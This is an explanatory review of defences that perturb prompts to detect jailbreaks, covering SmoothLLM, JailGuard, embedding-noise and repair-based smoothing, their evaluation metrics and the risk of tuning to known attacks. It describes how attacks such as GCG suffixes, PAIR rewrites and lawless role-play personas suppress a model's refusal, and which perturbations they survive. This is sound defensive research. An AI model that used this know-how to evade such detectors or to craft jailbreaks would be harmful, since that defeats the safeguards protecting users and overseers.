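# Searching for input disruptions that expose jailbreaks: methods, cost and overfitting to known attacks

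## Background: why disturbing a prompt can expose a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a language model answer a harmful request that its training would normally make it refuse. People have found many ways to word, decorate or disguise such requests to get an answer. One group of defences deliberately changes the incoming prompt and checks whether the model's response changes. This change, called a disruption, might swap a few characters, reword a sentence, or add noise to the embedding of a word (the list of numbers by which the model represents it). If the model would have answered the original prompt but refuses the changed one, the defender has reason to suspect a jailbreak.

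Whether this works depends on how refusal comes about inside a model, and on how close to a refusal a working jailbreak lies.

### How a model refuses, and what a jailbreak changes

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. Safety training changes those choices. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the traditional training target as binary, with the model learning either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent it could read in the prompt. As a result, refusals can depend more on a prompt's wording than on what it asks for. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound but refused a slightly blunter version that asked for the same information.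 GPT-5 was instead trained with a target that also rewards partial, safe answers, so a plain "I can't help with that" is a less clear-cut signal on newer models than it was on older ones.

Much of the effect of safety training is at the very start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for models whose training mainly changed the odds of the first few output tokens, enough to produce an apologetic opening. If such a model is led into a compliant opening instead, its safeguards quickly fail. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as the known condition of current models. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) relays a related observation that, during a jailbreak, the tokens that would begin a safety disclaimer often stay among the model's most likely next choices. This suggests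 that the refusal is still available but ranked below another opening, and that a small disturbance to the prompt might reverse the order.

Researchers have also looked for refusal in the model's internal activity. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one direction in the space of a model's activations that controls refusal. Erasing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later research that found families of such directions, and a separate direction that represents a request as harmful. A jailbroken model can therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

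Different jailbreaks interfere with different parts of this mechanism. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as the models read successful jailbreak prompts. A role-play prompt that assigns the model a lawless persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Fluent rewrites from an attack named PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, which suggests that refusal is not a single switch. Requests recast as computer code suppressed both signals. For the role-play and PAIR prompts, both signals came back strongly once the model began to answer, but too late to change the response.

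These measurements are mildly encouraging for detection. If the model's harm signal is still present, a disruption only has to restore the refusal. Otherwise it also has to restore the harm signal, which seems harder. This is an inference from the measurements. Chua and colleagues drew a different practical lesson and retrained the models to tie the harm and refusal signals together.

### The attacks that recur in the evidence

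Most tests of these detectors draw on the same few attacks. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of the detectors and tests it on five of these attacks. Role-play templates also appear in many other attack collections.

- **GCG** leaves the harmful request readable and appends a suffix of nonsensical characters.
- **PAIR** produces fluent, meaningful prompts, written by a second language model.
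- **Random search** produces a written prompt followed by a machine-chosen suffix.
- **I-FSJ** produces a prompt filled with demonstrations of an assistant complying, along with special formatting tokens.
- **AutoDAN-Turbo** produces prompts that draw on a range of persuasive or disguising strategies.
- **Role-play templates** are stories or personas, usually written by people, with a slot for the harmful request.

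Semantic jailbreaks are fluent prompts that work through their meaning or framing. The distinction between them and suffix attacks recurs throughout the subject, but researchers define it differently. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) classes PAIR as a token-level attack, along with GCG, while other papers class it as semantic. A detection figure for "semantic attacks" therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacks it covers.

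### The fragility argument

Lin and colleagues explain most fully why disruption should work. An attack method starts with a plain harmful request, which the model refuses, and revises it repeatedly until a version gets through. If this takes many tries, the versions that work must be few and scattered among those that fail. A slight change to a working prompt will therefore probably produce one of the nearby failures. Because the attack started from a refused request, the model's response to the changed prompt will probably look like a refusal too. A harmless prompt has no refused prompts nearby, so the same change should leave its answer roughly as it was.

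*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly that attack prompts of every kind are less robust than harmless ones, because attackers build them from elaborate templates or through long searches, and any minor edit may break them. Its detector therefore flags a prompt when the answers to several altered copies of it disagree. It also flags the prompt when every answer is a refusal.

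All this is a hypothesis, and it is better supported for some attacks than for others. GCG fits the premise that attacks are found by repeated trial. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG's default implementation queries a model about 256,000 times to produce one suffix. PAIR needs only a small number of queries, and a hand-written role-play template that works for many different requests may have needed no automated search. The logic also has a gap, because working prompts can be a tiny fraction of all possible text even if most small changes to them produce prompts that also work. For example, a story about a villain is still a story about a villain after a paraphrase, so it may still work as a jailbreak.

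The best direct evidence for the hypothesis is an exhaustive scan by Lin and colleagues. They took successful jailbreaks from all five of their attacks, added noise to the embeddings, and varied the noise strength from −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05. At least one strength produced a refusal for every jailbreak they sampled, and none did for harmless prompts. This result is weaker than it may sound, because the scan tries about 1,200 strengths and a single refusal is enough to count as a success. The strengths that produced refusals were also interleaved with strengths that changed nothing, although the researchers had expected a continuous band of moderate strengths to work. The scan therefore supports the claim that some noise strength in the scanned range will produce a refusal, but it does not show that an arbitrary small change will. Earlier tests count against that stronger claim. Kumarappan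 and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that attack success falls gradually as more characters change.

### SmoothLLM, the starting point

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues published in October 2023, is the point of comparison for most later detectors of this type. It is based on the observation that changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix usually stops the attack from working.

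1. Make N copies of the incoming prompt.
2. In each copy, change a share q of the characters at random. The method offers three types of change: inserting extra characters, swapping characters for random ones, or overwriting one continuous patch.
3. Run the model on every copy and judge whether each answer is a jailbreak. In the GCG tests the judge was a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any answer without one of them counted as a jailbreak.
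4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the answers from the winning side.

The changes fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender does not know where a suffix begins or whether there is one. The GCG prompts for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, averaged 168 characters, about 95 of them in the suffix. When q, the share of characters changed, is 10%, a swap disruption picks 16 characters. On average, nine are in the suffix and the other seven damage the request itself. SmoothLLM as published returns an answer without raising an alarm, but a defender can turn it into a detector by reporting the vote instead of acting on it.

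Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, another open model, and on 51% of requests to Llama 2. With q at 10% and only two copies, swaps cut those figures to 13.9% and 3.1%. With more than six copies, swaps cut both to below 1%. The defence was less effective against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent. On a set of requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, ten copies with q at 5% cut PAIR's success from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. The drop was much larger on GPT-3.5, from 76% to 12%.

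SmoothLLM runs the model N times for each prompt, even when nobody is attacking, and its random changes reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with q at 5%, twenty copies and patch changes. The defence was also less effective in a recent test than in early ones. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran it on six hosted models, including GPT-5.2, against 16 attacks, and the average attack success rate fell only from 26.5% to 22.8%.

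Robey and colleagues set q, N and the type of change by hand. For their headline comparison, they tried five values of q between 2% and 20% and every N from 5 to 10, then plotted the combination that did best. They suggested that such a sweep might work in practice, and that future research could find better ways to choose the values. A setting chosen because it did best on one batch of attacks will tend to look better on that batch than on the next. The setting also stays the same for every prompt, whether the prompt contains a garbled suffix or a page of fiction.

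### What automated search changes

Automated search replaces that hand-picked setting and can run at two different times. Tuning in advance means searching once, on collected attacks, for disruptions that then stay the same for every prompt. For JailGuard, which works this way on text, Zhang and colleagues wrote eight ways of altering a prompt, from deleting characters to translating it into another language and back. They tested each on a development set and kept a weighted mixture of three. They warn that the settings are specific to the model and may not work on attacks outside the collection.

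Per-prompt search looks for an effective disruption separately for each incoming prompt. The detector of Lin and colleagues tries different noise on the prompt's embeddings until the model refuses or the search budget, the largest number of disrupted versions it may try, runs out. If the model refuses within the budget, the detector flags the prompt as a jailbreak. The method doesn't need one disruption that works on every attack, but it must spend compute on a new search for each prompt, and it gives each harmless prompt many chances to trigger a refusal.

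Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Adding noise to embeddings requires the model's internals, which in practice means running the model oneself. JailGuard needs only the model's answers, so it can protect a model that its user reaches through a provider's interface. To test disruptions on hosted models such as GPT-4.1, Lin and colleagues also search on an open stand-in model, translate the disruptions they find back into words, and try the altered prompts on the hosted models.

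### Measuring a detector

The same three rates appear in every evaluation. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts on an undefended model, and 300 of those attempts obtain a harmful answer. The evaluator runs the detector on those 300 prompts and on 2,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak prompts | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

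The detection rate is the share of successful jailbreak prompts that the detector flags, here 240 of 300, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 20 of 2,000, or 1%. The attack success rate is the share of all attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Without the detector it is 300 of 1,000, or 30%, and if the system blocks everything flagged it falls to 60 of 1,000, or 6%. The 700 failed attempts are included in the denominator of the attack success rate but not in that of the detection rate.

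For a fixed set of attempts, the success rate with the detector equals the success rate without it multiplied by one minus the detection rate, which is the share of successful prompts the detector catches. Lin and colleagues' published figures fit this. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded in 60% of attempts on Qwen 2.5, their detector caught 52% of the successful prompts, and 29% of attempts still succeeded. A reader who saw only the 29% could not tell how much the detector had lowered the success rate.

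A low attack success rate can also come from a weak attack. Robey and colleagues measured GCG's success rate on an undefended Llama 2 as 51% in one experiment and 2% in another, which used a different benchmark with its own attack prompts and judging rule. No detector could improve much on 2%. The rate also falls when an attack confuses the model. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plainly worded harmful requests but to only 24.8%, on average, after attacks had rewritten them. In some cases the model could not work out what the rewritten text was asking. A disruption can also garble a prompt so badly that the model cannot tell what it asks, and the resulting drop in attack success rate will count as a success for the defence.

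## Choosing what to change, how strongly, and which response counts as a warning

Before searching, the defender needs a set of disruptions to choose from and a rule for deciding whether one has worked. SmoothLLM sets both by hand, using random character changes at a single strength and a majority vote over the answers. Later detectors offer many more options. The two choices depend on each other, because a disruption that is too weak for one rule can be strong enough for another.

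### What to change, and where

The smallest text disruptions change characters. JailGuard, Zhang and colleagues' detector, can insert a fixed string at random points, overwrite characters with that string, delete characters, or scatter punctuation. Word-level disruptions replace words with synonyms or remove them. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023), for example, describes a defence that drops random parts of the prompt. Other methods rewrite the whole prompt. JailGuard can translate it into a random language and back. Semantic smoothing, as Pratap and colleagues describe it, paraphrases or summarises several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers.

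A defender who runs the model can also add noise to its embeddings, as Lin and colleagues' detector does. RESTA, the defence in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), also does this and combines the disturbed copies while the model generates its answer. For models that accept images, JailGuard has ten transformations, including rotating, cropping, blurring and masking a small patch. On the open model MiniGPT-4, the transformations' accuracy ranged only from 76.9% to 81.1%.

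For text, the best choice depends on the attack. Lin, Niu and colleagues, who also developed the embedding-noise detector, tested this in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). They made ten copies of each prompt, disturbed 10% of each copy and counted the attacks that still succeeded.

| Disruption | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 98 |
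| Insert characters | 6 | 78 |
| Swap characters | 3 | 72 |
| Overwrite a patch of characters | 10 | 78 |
| Insert words | 23 | 60 |
| Delete words | 26 | 60 |
| Substitute words | 17 | 50 |

Character changes break GCG's suffixes, but a model can usually still understand PAIR's fluent prose despite the typos. Word changes affect PAIR more, but even the best of them left half the attacks working. Because a defender doesn't know which attack is coming, the paper's own method picks at random from character and word changes.

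Most disruptions fall at random across the prompt. JailGuard also has targeted versions of insertion and replacement, which exploit the tendency of role-play jailbreaks to repeat themselves. The detector counts how often each word occurs in the prompt and scores each sentence by adding up the counts of its words. It then disrupts the three highest-scoring sentences at five times the normal rate. In one of the paper's examples, a persona's name occurs 19 times, so the sentences that establish the persona score highest and receive most of the changes. Long sentences can also score highly simply because they have more words to add up.

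### How strongly to change it

Each kind of disruption has its own unit of strength, and the units can't be converted into one another. SmoothLLM typically changes 5% or 10% of the characters, while JailGuard normally changes 0.5%. At JailGuard's rate, about 43% of the copies of an average 168-character GCG prompt would be unchanged. JailGuard can work with such light changes partly because one odd answer among eight is enough to trigger its warning, and partly because its test collection contains no GCG prompts.

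Changing more of the prompt usually blocks more attacks, up to a point. In tests of their disrupt-and-rectify method, Lin and colleagues found that the attack success rate depended more on the share of the prompt changed than on the number of copies. Robey and colleagues found an upper limit, which they call the incoherency threshold. With four or fewer copies, swapping 20% of the characters sometimes let more attacks through than swapping fewer. The model had often replied that the prompt was a jumble of unrelated words and symbols, and because that reply contained none of the stock refusal phrases, the judge counted it as a jailbreak. Robey and colleagues advise making changes small enough that the prompt keeps its meaning.

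### Which response counts as a warning

Under a majority rule, the detector raises an alarm when most of the disturbed copies produce a refusal. An occasional stray refusal doesn't cause a false alarm, but the disruption has to stop the attack in more than half of the copies. Zhang and colleagues describe a role-play attack on GPT-3.5 that got past SmoothLLM because only one of its eight copies produced a refusal.

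A detector that flags a prompt on any single refusal would have caught it. The embedding-noise detector of Lin and colleagues uses this rule, but the rule can also flag harmless prompts. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* points out that dropping random parts of a harmless question can remove essential information, and the model may then say that it cannot answer, in words that resemble a refusal. The paper's defence therefore estimates the share of disturbed copies that draw a refusal and flags the prompt only if that share exceeds a small threshold.

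How much this matters depends on the disruption. Lin and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 2% or less for embedding noise with the single-refusal rule on two sets of general instructions, AlpacaEval and IFEval. Neither set focuses on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, where a model may already be close to refusing, so the rate on such questions could be higher.

Robey and colleagues tried something close to the single-refusal rule in a variant of SmoothLLM, where one safe-looking answer among ten is enough to make the vote safe. PAIR's success rate fell only from 47% to 43% on Vicuna and stayed at 25% on GPT-4. These figures are hard to interpret because they do not seem to match the paper's description of the variant. According to that description, the variant returns the answer to the undisturbed prompt whenever the vote is safe, and for a working jailbreak that would be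 the harmful answer.

Both the majority rule and the single-refusal rule depend on recognising a refusal, and matching against a list of phrases is a poor way to do this. Robey and colleagues took their lists from the published code for GCG. The list for hosted models includes "creativity" and "positivity", so a harmless answer about creativity would count as a refusal. The partial, safe answers that newer models give may contain no stock phrase and so be missed.

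### JailGuard's disagreement score, step by step

JailGuard mostly avoids the need to recognise refusals by comparing the answers with one another. Zhang and colleagues compute the disagreement as follows.

1. Make N disturbed copies of the prompt, eight by default, and collect the model's answers.
2. Turn each answer into a vector (a list of numbers) by averaging ready-made vectors for its words.
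3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of answers, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and is 1 when the directions are identical. The results form a table with N rows and N columns.
4. Divide each row by its total, so that its entries add up to 1. The row is now a distribution that describes how similar one answer is to each of the others, relative to the rest.
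5. Compare every pair of rows using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For rows P and Q it is the sum, over all positions k, of P(k) × ln(P(k)/Q(k)). It is zero when the rows are the same.
6. Flag the prompt if any of these values reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

JailGuard needs its separate rule for prompts that draw only refusals because those answers all look alike, which puts the score close to zero.

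In an invented example with three copies, answers A and B give nearly the same instructions and answer C is a refusal.

| Answer | Similarity to A, B and C | Row after division by its total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.392, 0.373, 0.235 |
| B | 0.95, 1.00, 0.60 | 0.373, 0.392, 0.235 |
| C | 0.60, 0.60, 1.00 | 0.273, 0.273, 0.455 |

The divergence between rows A and B is 0.001. The divergence of row C from row A is

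0.273 × ln(0.273/0.392) + 0.273 × ln(0.273/0.373) + 0.455 × ln(0.455/0.235) = −0.099 − 0.085 + 0.299 = 0.115.

This is well above 0.02, so JailGuard flags the prompt. If C were instead an ordinary answer in different words, with a similarity of 0.90 to the other two, the largest divergence would be 0.004 and the prompt would pass. In this example, the largest divergence reaches the threshold when C's similarity to the others drops to about 0.80.

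One odd answer is enough to flag a request, so the score behaves more like the single-refusal rule than a majority vote. The odd answer doesn't have to be a refusal, which helps catch attacks but causes false alarms on open-ended requests. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking for names for a friendly Telegram group, where the model suggests different names each time. A request for code imitating a "fake chatbot" passed easily, with scores between 0.002 and 0.013, although some other detectors blocked it because of its wording.

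The exact threshold does not seem to matter much. For most disruptions, accuracy on the development set stayed at about 80% with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.1. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

### Comparing the signals on the same disruptions

Zhang and colleagues also compared two warning signals using the same disruptions, JailGuard's own tuned mixture. The disagreement score caught 86.1% of attacks, while a SmoothLLM-style vote based on refusal phrases caught 41.8%. However, half of the 4,000 text attacks in the collection were prompt injections, which insert instructions that divert a model to a different task. When a disruption breaks a prompt injection, the model may return to its original task, which leaves no refusal for the vote to detect. The comparison therefore probably overstates the disagreement score's advantage for jailbreaks alone.

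In the same tests, applying the disagreement score to SmoothLLM's character swaps raised the share of attacks caught from 45.0% to 84.5%. It also raised the false-alarm rate from about 6% to about 36%, as calculated from the published accuracy and detection figures, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Heavy character changes alter the answers to harmless prompts as well. A majority vote filters out most of those alterations, but if one odd answer is enough to raise an alarm, the disruption has to be gentle.

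### Which single text disruption worked best

Zhang and colleagues ran each of JailGuard's eight text disruptions separately on GPT-3.5, using the disagreement score and eight copies. The collection contained 4,000 successful attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 60% accurate. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the other two columns.

| Disruption | Accuracy (%) | Attacks caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
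|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 75.21 | 79.30 | 28 |
| Translation and back | 80.93 | 83.43 | 21 |
| Random replacement | 80.95 | 78.23 | 17 |
| Random insertion | 81.31 | 70.18 | 11 |
| Punctuation | 81.40 | 65.70 | 8 |
| Targeted replacement | 82.02 | 84.23 | 19 |
| Random deletion | 82.40 | 75.35 | 13 |
| Targeted insertion | 84.73 | 79.15 | 12 |

Punctuation and translation score within half a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but translation catches many more attacks and raises more than twice as many false alarms. Even a false-alarm rate of 8% would be too high for most services, where nearly every prompt is harmless. The researchers also used 70% of the same collection to choose the threshold, so these figures may somewhat overstate performance.

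Rewording works on long role-play templates because it changes all of the text. Punctuation was among the weakest disruptions against these templates, since a few stray marks leave the story and its instructions intact. Translating the prompt into another language and back correctly flagged 90.3% of the hand-written template attacks. Replacing words with synonyms flagged 96.8% of prompts from TAP, an attack in which a language model refines fluent prompts over many rounds. The paper describes synonym replacement as effective on long jailbreaks in one place, but as weaker than most disruptions on templates in another.

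Rewording can also trigger false warnings on harmless prompts. A synonym can change the meaning of a short question enough to produce a different answer, which raises the disagreement score.

Targeted insertion provides the best evidence that the location of a disruption matters. It caught nine percentage points more attacks than random insertion, with almost the same false-alarm rate. Most of the gain came on long prompts with elaborate templates, where the repeated sentences are easy to find. Targeted replacement also caught more attacks than random replacement, but with slightly more false alarms.

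### An exhaustive survey of embedding noise

Text disruptions are also harder to measure, because the number of characters or words changed is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Lin and colleagues give the example that deleting "not" can reverse a sentence, while deleting "a" hardly affects it. Nearby points in the embedding space tend to have related meanings, so the size of the noise there is a better guide to the change in meaning.

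The researchers compared the options with the same exhaustive scan that tested the fragility hypothesis, over noise strengths from −30 to +30. Strength is defined in the paper as a squared length, which cannot be negative, so the sign presumably gives the direction of the noise. They sorted the model's responses into refusals, answers largely unaffected by the noise, and gibberish. They present most of the comparisons as coloured bars for individual prompts, without a detection rate for each option, so the rankings below are qualitative.

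Adding noise to the embeddings worked better than changing the text or adding noise to the hidden states, which are the intermediate results of the model's later layers. Hidden-state noise had to be very strong and even then rarely produced a refusal, and it worked less often in deeper layers. The researchers suggest that noise added early grows as it passes through the remaining layers.

Disturbing the last token of the prompt worked better than disturbing random tokens, the three most harmful words as chosen by a language model, or words that set up a fictional scene. The fictional words did slightly better than the harmful ones, which did about as well as random tokens. The final detector uses the last token and random tokens because neither requires another model to pick words.

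A dimension is one position in an embedding's list of numbers. No single dimension worked better than the others, and changing 5, 10 or 20 at once worked no better than changing one. The detector therefore changes one dimension at random.

Lin and colleagues say the last token has an advantage because it summarises everything before it. That is true deeper in the model, but at the embedding layer the last token's numbers represent only that token. Another possible explanation is that the last token is closest to where the answer begins, and much of safety training affects the first few words of the answer. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

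Some results favour disturbing embeddings over text. In the same paper's comparison of complete defences, RESTA randomly disturbs the embeddings of each copy of the prompt, while SmoothLLM randomly changes the characters. On Vicuna, the PAIR attack succeeded in 30% of attempts against RESTA and 55% against SmoothLLM. Vicuna scored 50.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary helpfulness, with RESTA and 27.8 with SmoothLLM, compared with 61.5 undefended. The two defences also combine their copies differently, so the gaps may not be due to the noise alone.

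### Why no moderate strength is safe to fix

In the survey, strengths that produced a refusal alternated with strengths that changed nothing, which is the most important result for anyone designing a search. Only the gibberish appeared in a predictable range, mostly at strengths above 20.

A defender therefore cannot use one moderate strength, such as 15, for every prompt. That strength might produce a refusal for one jailbreak and do nothing to the next, even if a slightly different one would have worked. Common search shortcuts also fail. Repeatedly halving the range works only if every strength on one side of some point produces a refusal, and here no such point exists. Large steps can skip the strengths that work, and very small steps waste many queries. The researchers instead guide the search towards a few embeddings that often produced refusals in the survey, then try strengths at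 random.

Random character changes are less exposed to this problem. When SmoothLLM changes 10% of a prompt's characters, it picks different ones in each copy, so it tries several disruptions even at a fixed strength. Adding noise to the embedding with a fixed strength, token and dimension produces the same disturbed prompt every time, so repeating it adds almost nothing.

The alternating pattern also affects the choice of warning signal. If many strengths leave a jailbreak's answer unchanged, a majority vote across strengths could easily miss the jailbreak. The single-refusal rule needs a refusal at only one strength, so it suits a search that stops at the first refusal.

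### Repairing each copy before the model reads it

A model can respond unpredictably to heavily disturbed text because it saw little like it in training. It may misread a harmless request or reply that the prompt makes no sense. In their second paper, Lin and colleagues propose disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, which repairs each disturbed copy before the model answers it. In an earlier method, self-denoised smoothing, Pratap and colleagues masked random words and asked the model to fill them in, but they aimed to make text classifiers more robust and claimed no guarantee against jailbreaks. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing has four steps.

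1. Make N copies of the prompt and disturb a share q of each one, using character or word changes chosen at random.
2. Repair each copy with one of seven operations: correcting spelling, changing verb tenses, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting.
3. Send the repaired copies to the model and judge whether each response is an acceptance or a refusal.
4. Take a majority vote. If acceptances win, return the answer to the original prompt. Otherwise return one of the refusals.

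The researchers argue that the repair is unlikely to undo the disruption and restore the jailbreak, because the disruption changes a few words while the repair rewrites the whole prompt. In their GCG example, the repair left the harmful request in plain language and turned the nonsense suffix into a few fluent but irrelevant instructions. The model refused the repaired prompt.

Repair also helps harmless users. When one test prompt asked for a letter written entirely in lowercase, the model ignored that instruction after the disruption but followed it after the repair.

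The method can choose the repair operation at random or use a small neural network trained to pick one for each prompt. Training rewards choices that lead the model to refuse jailbreaks and answer harmless prompts well. The table gives attack success rates for two of the models tested, and the last column gives Qwen 2.5's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| Defence | Vicuna, PAIR (%) | Vicuna, AutoDAN-Turbo (%) | Qwen 2.5, PAIR (%) | Qwen 2.5, AutoDAN-Turbo (%) | Qwen 2.5, instructions (%) |
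|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 80 | 32 | 60 | 61.6 |
| SmoothLLM | 52 | 52 | 24 | 53 | 31.3 |
| Semantic smoothing, trained choice | 22 | 44 | 14 | 46 | 56.2 |
| Disrupt and repair, random choice | 36 | 51 | 20 | 52 | 52.4 |
| Disrupt and repair, trained choice | 20 | 38 | 10 | 38 | 58.0 |

Repair most clearly benefits ordinary use. SmoothLLM halved Qwen's accuracy on instructions, while disrupt-and-repair with a trained choice of repairs lowered it by less than four percentage points. The benefit against attacks depends more on the training. With randomly chosen repairs, the method was barely better than SmoothLLM against AutoDAN-Turbo on either model. Because the training uses jailbreak prompts, the better results it produces might not carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

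Against GCG, the version trained to choose repairs cut the attack's success rate to zero on Vicuna and Llama 2 and to 1% on Qwen 2.5. Without the repair stage, the rates were 7.2% on Vicuna, 0.5% on Llama 2 and 10.3% on Qwen 2.5. With randomly chosen repairs, they were 3.4%, 0.3% and 3.1%, so even random repairs help on Vicuna and Qwen 2.5. The guarantee in the paper's title is a bound on the majority vote, and it applies only if the model is more likely than not to refuse a single disturbed copy.

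The researchers also plotted a small sample of prompts in the embedding space before and after treatment. The prompts had moved noticeably further when the defence failed than when it succeeded, so in that sample a larger change to the prompt did not make a refusal more likely.

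## Tuning a fixed set of disruptions in advance

Testing disruptions one at a time shows which works best alone, but not which mixture works best or how well untested settings would work. An automated search, run once before the detector is deployed, can cover many more options.

### The common procedure

1. Collect jailbreaks that work on the model to be protected, along with harmless prompts like those its users send.
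2. Define the candidates: which disruptions the search may use, where, how strongly and in what proportions.
3. Run each candidate on both collections and score it with a formula called the objective.
4. Let a search program propose new candidates, guided by the scores so far.
5. Freeze the best candidate and test it on prompts that played no part in the search.

The settings the search selects depend on which attacks are in the collection. For JailGuard, Zhang and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that had obtained a fully harmful answer from GPT-3.5, and two researchers spent about ten days each checking them by hand. Only two of the 300 prompts produced by DeepInception, an attack that nests a request inside layers of fiction, passed. Unless the defender reweights the collection, an attack with two prompts has almost no influence on the result. Prompt injections made up half of JailGuard's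 text attacks, so the selected settings suit injections as much as jailbreaks.

*A Novel Defense Method against Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kaška, 2026) found that the dataset a harmful request came from predicted an attack's success better than the attack technique did. A collection that applies twenty techniques to one list of requests may therefore be less varied than it looks.

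### What the objective must contain

If the objective only measures how many jailbreaks fail, disruptions that garble every prompt can score well, so the objective also has to reward good answers to harmless prompts.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version of the objective, which adds the average score over the jailbreaks to the average score over the harmless prompts. A jailbreak scores +1 if the model refuses it and −1 if the model answers. A harmless prompt scores +1 if the model answers correctly and −1 otherwise. The table shows the total score in three idealised cases.

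| Effect of the disruption | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Makes the model refuse everything | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stops only the jailbreaks | +1 | +1 | 2 |

A disruption that ruins every prompt now scores no better than no disruption at all. The equal weights may still not suit a service where nearly every prompt is harmless.

Overall accuracy also counts both attacks and harmless prompts, but it weights each by its share of the collection. With JailGuard's 4,000 text attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point lowers accuracy as much as missing another 1.5% of attacks. If only one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a detector that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate, and a search that maximized accuracy might well select it. A defender can avoid this by setting the highest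 acceptable false-alarm rate and searching for the best detection rate within that limit.

### JailGuard's search for a mixture

The best single disruption varied with the attack. Synonym replacement, for example, did best on the simplest prompt injections. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched for a mixture of disruptions, from which the detector picks one at random for each of its eight copies of the input.

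The search needed no new answers from the model. The researchers had already collected eight answers per prompt for each of the eight text disruptions when testing them separately, or about 450,000 answers for the 7,000 prompts in the development set. An off-the-shelf optimisation tool proposed mixtures of these disruptions. For each mixture, the search drew stored answers in the proposed proportions, calculated their disagreement score and checked whether the verdict was correct. The answers can be reused because the model answers each copy separately, so its answer to a translated copy doesn't depend on how the other copies were disrupted. Reusing them also limits the search, because changing a disruption's strength would require new answers.

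The winning text mixture used targeted insertion with a probability of 0.52, and punctuation and translation with a probability of 0.24 each. It reached 86.14% accuracy, 1.4 percentage points more than the best single disruption, targeted insertion. The winning image mixture used rotation, blurring and posterisation (reducing the number of colour levels), with probabilities of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.21. It reached 82.90% accuracy, compared with 81.10% for the best single image disruption, conversion to greyscale.

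Neither mixture consists of the three disruptions that performed best individually. The text mixture includes translation, which ranked seventh of the eight text disruptions for accuracy, and the image mixture includes neither of the top two image disruptions. The text disruptions may complement each other, with translation catching attacks that punctuation misses.

The researchers also tested mixtures that skipped part of the search. The false-alarm rates in the table again follow from the other two columns, and the search had already used most of the prompts.

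| Text disruptions | Accuracy (%) | Attacks caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned mixture | 86.14 | 86.10 | 14 |
| Same three disruptions, random probabilities | 82.97 | 84.95 | 18 |
| Random choice from all eight | 82.31 | 83.50 | 18 |
| Poor set of three, tuned probabilities | 79.18 | 83.88 | 24 |
| Targeted insertion alone | 84.73 | 79.15 | 12 |

All four mixtures caught between 83% and 87% of attacks, so the main benefit of the search was fewer false alarms. Mixing without tuning was less accurate than targeted insertion alone. A mixture can also cause false alarms of its own when each disruption produces consistent answers to a harmless prompt but the answers differ between disruptions, which raises the disagreement score.

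The 79.18% figure probably overstates the value of choosing the right disruptions. The poor set contained random insertion, synonym replacement and random deletion. If the tuned probabilities apply in that order, synonym replacement, the least accurate text disruption, was used for about half the copies. Zhang and colleagues also give only one result for each variant, so it is unclear how much another random choice would have changed the figures.

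In most of the cases the tuned mixture got wrong, at least one of its three disruptions would have given the right verdict alone. Chance plays a part in these errors, since with eight draws about one prompt in nine gets no translated copy. Avoiding all of these errors would have raised the mixture's accuracy to 95.89% on text and 98.20% on images. Those figures rely on hindsight, because no one knows in advance which disruption will give the right verdict, but they suggest that matching the disruption to the prompt could improve accuracy a lot.

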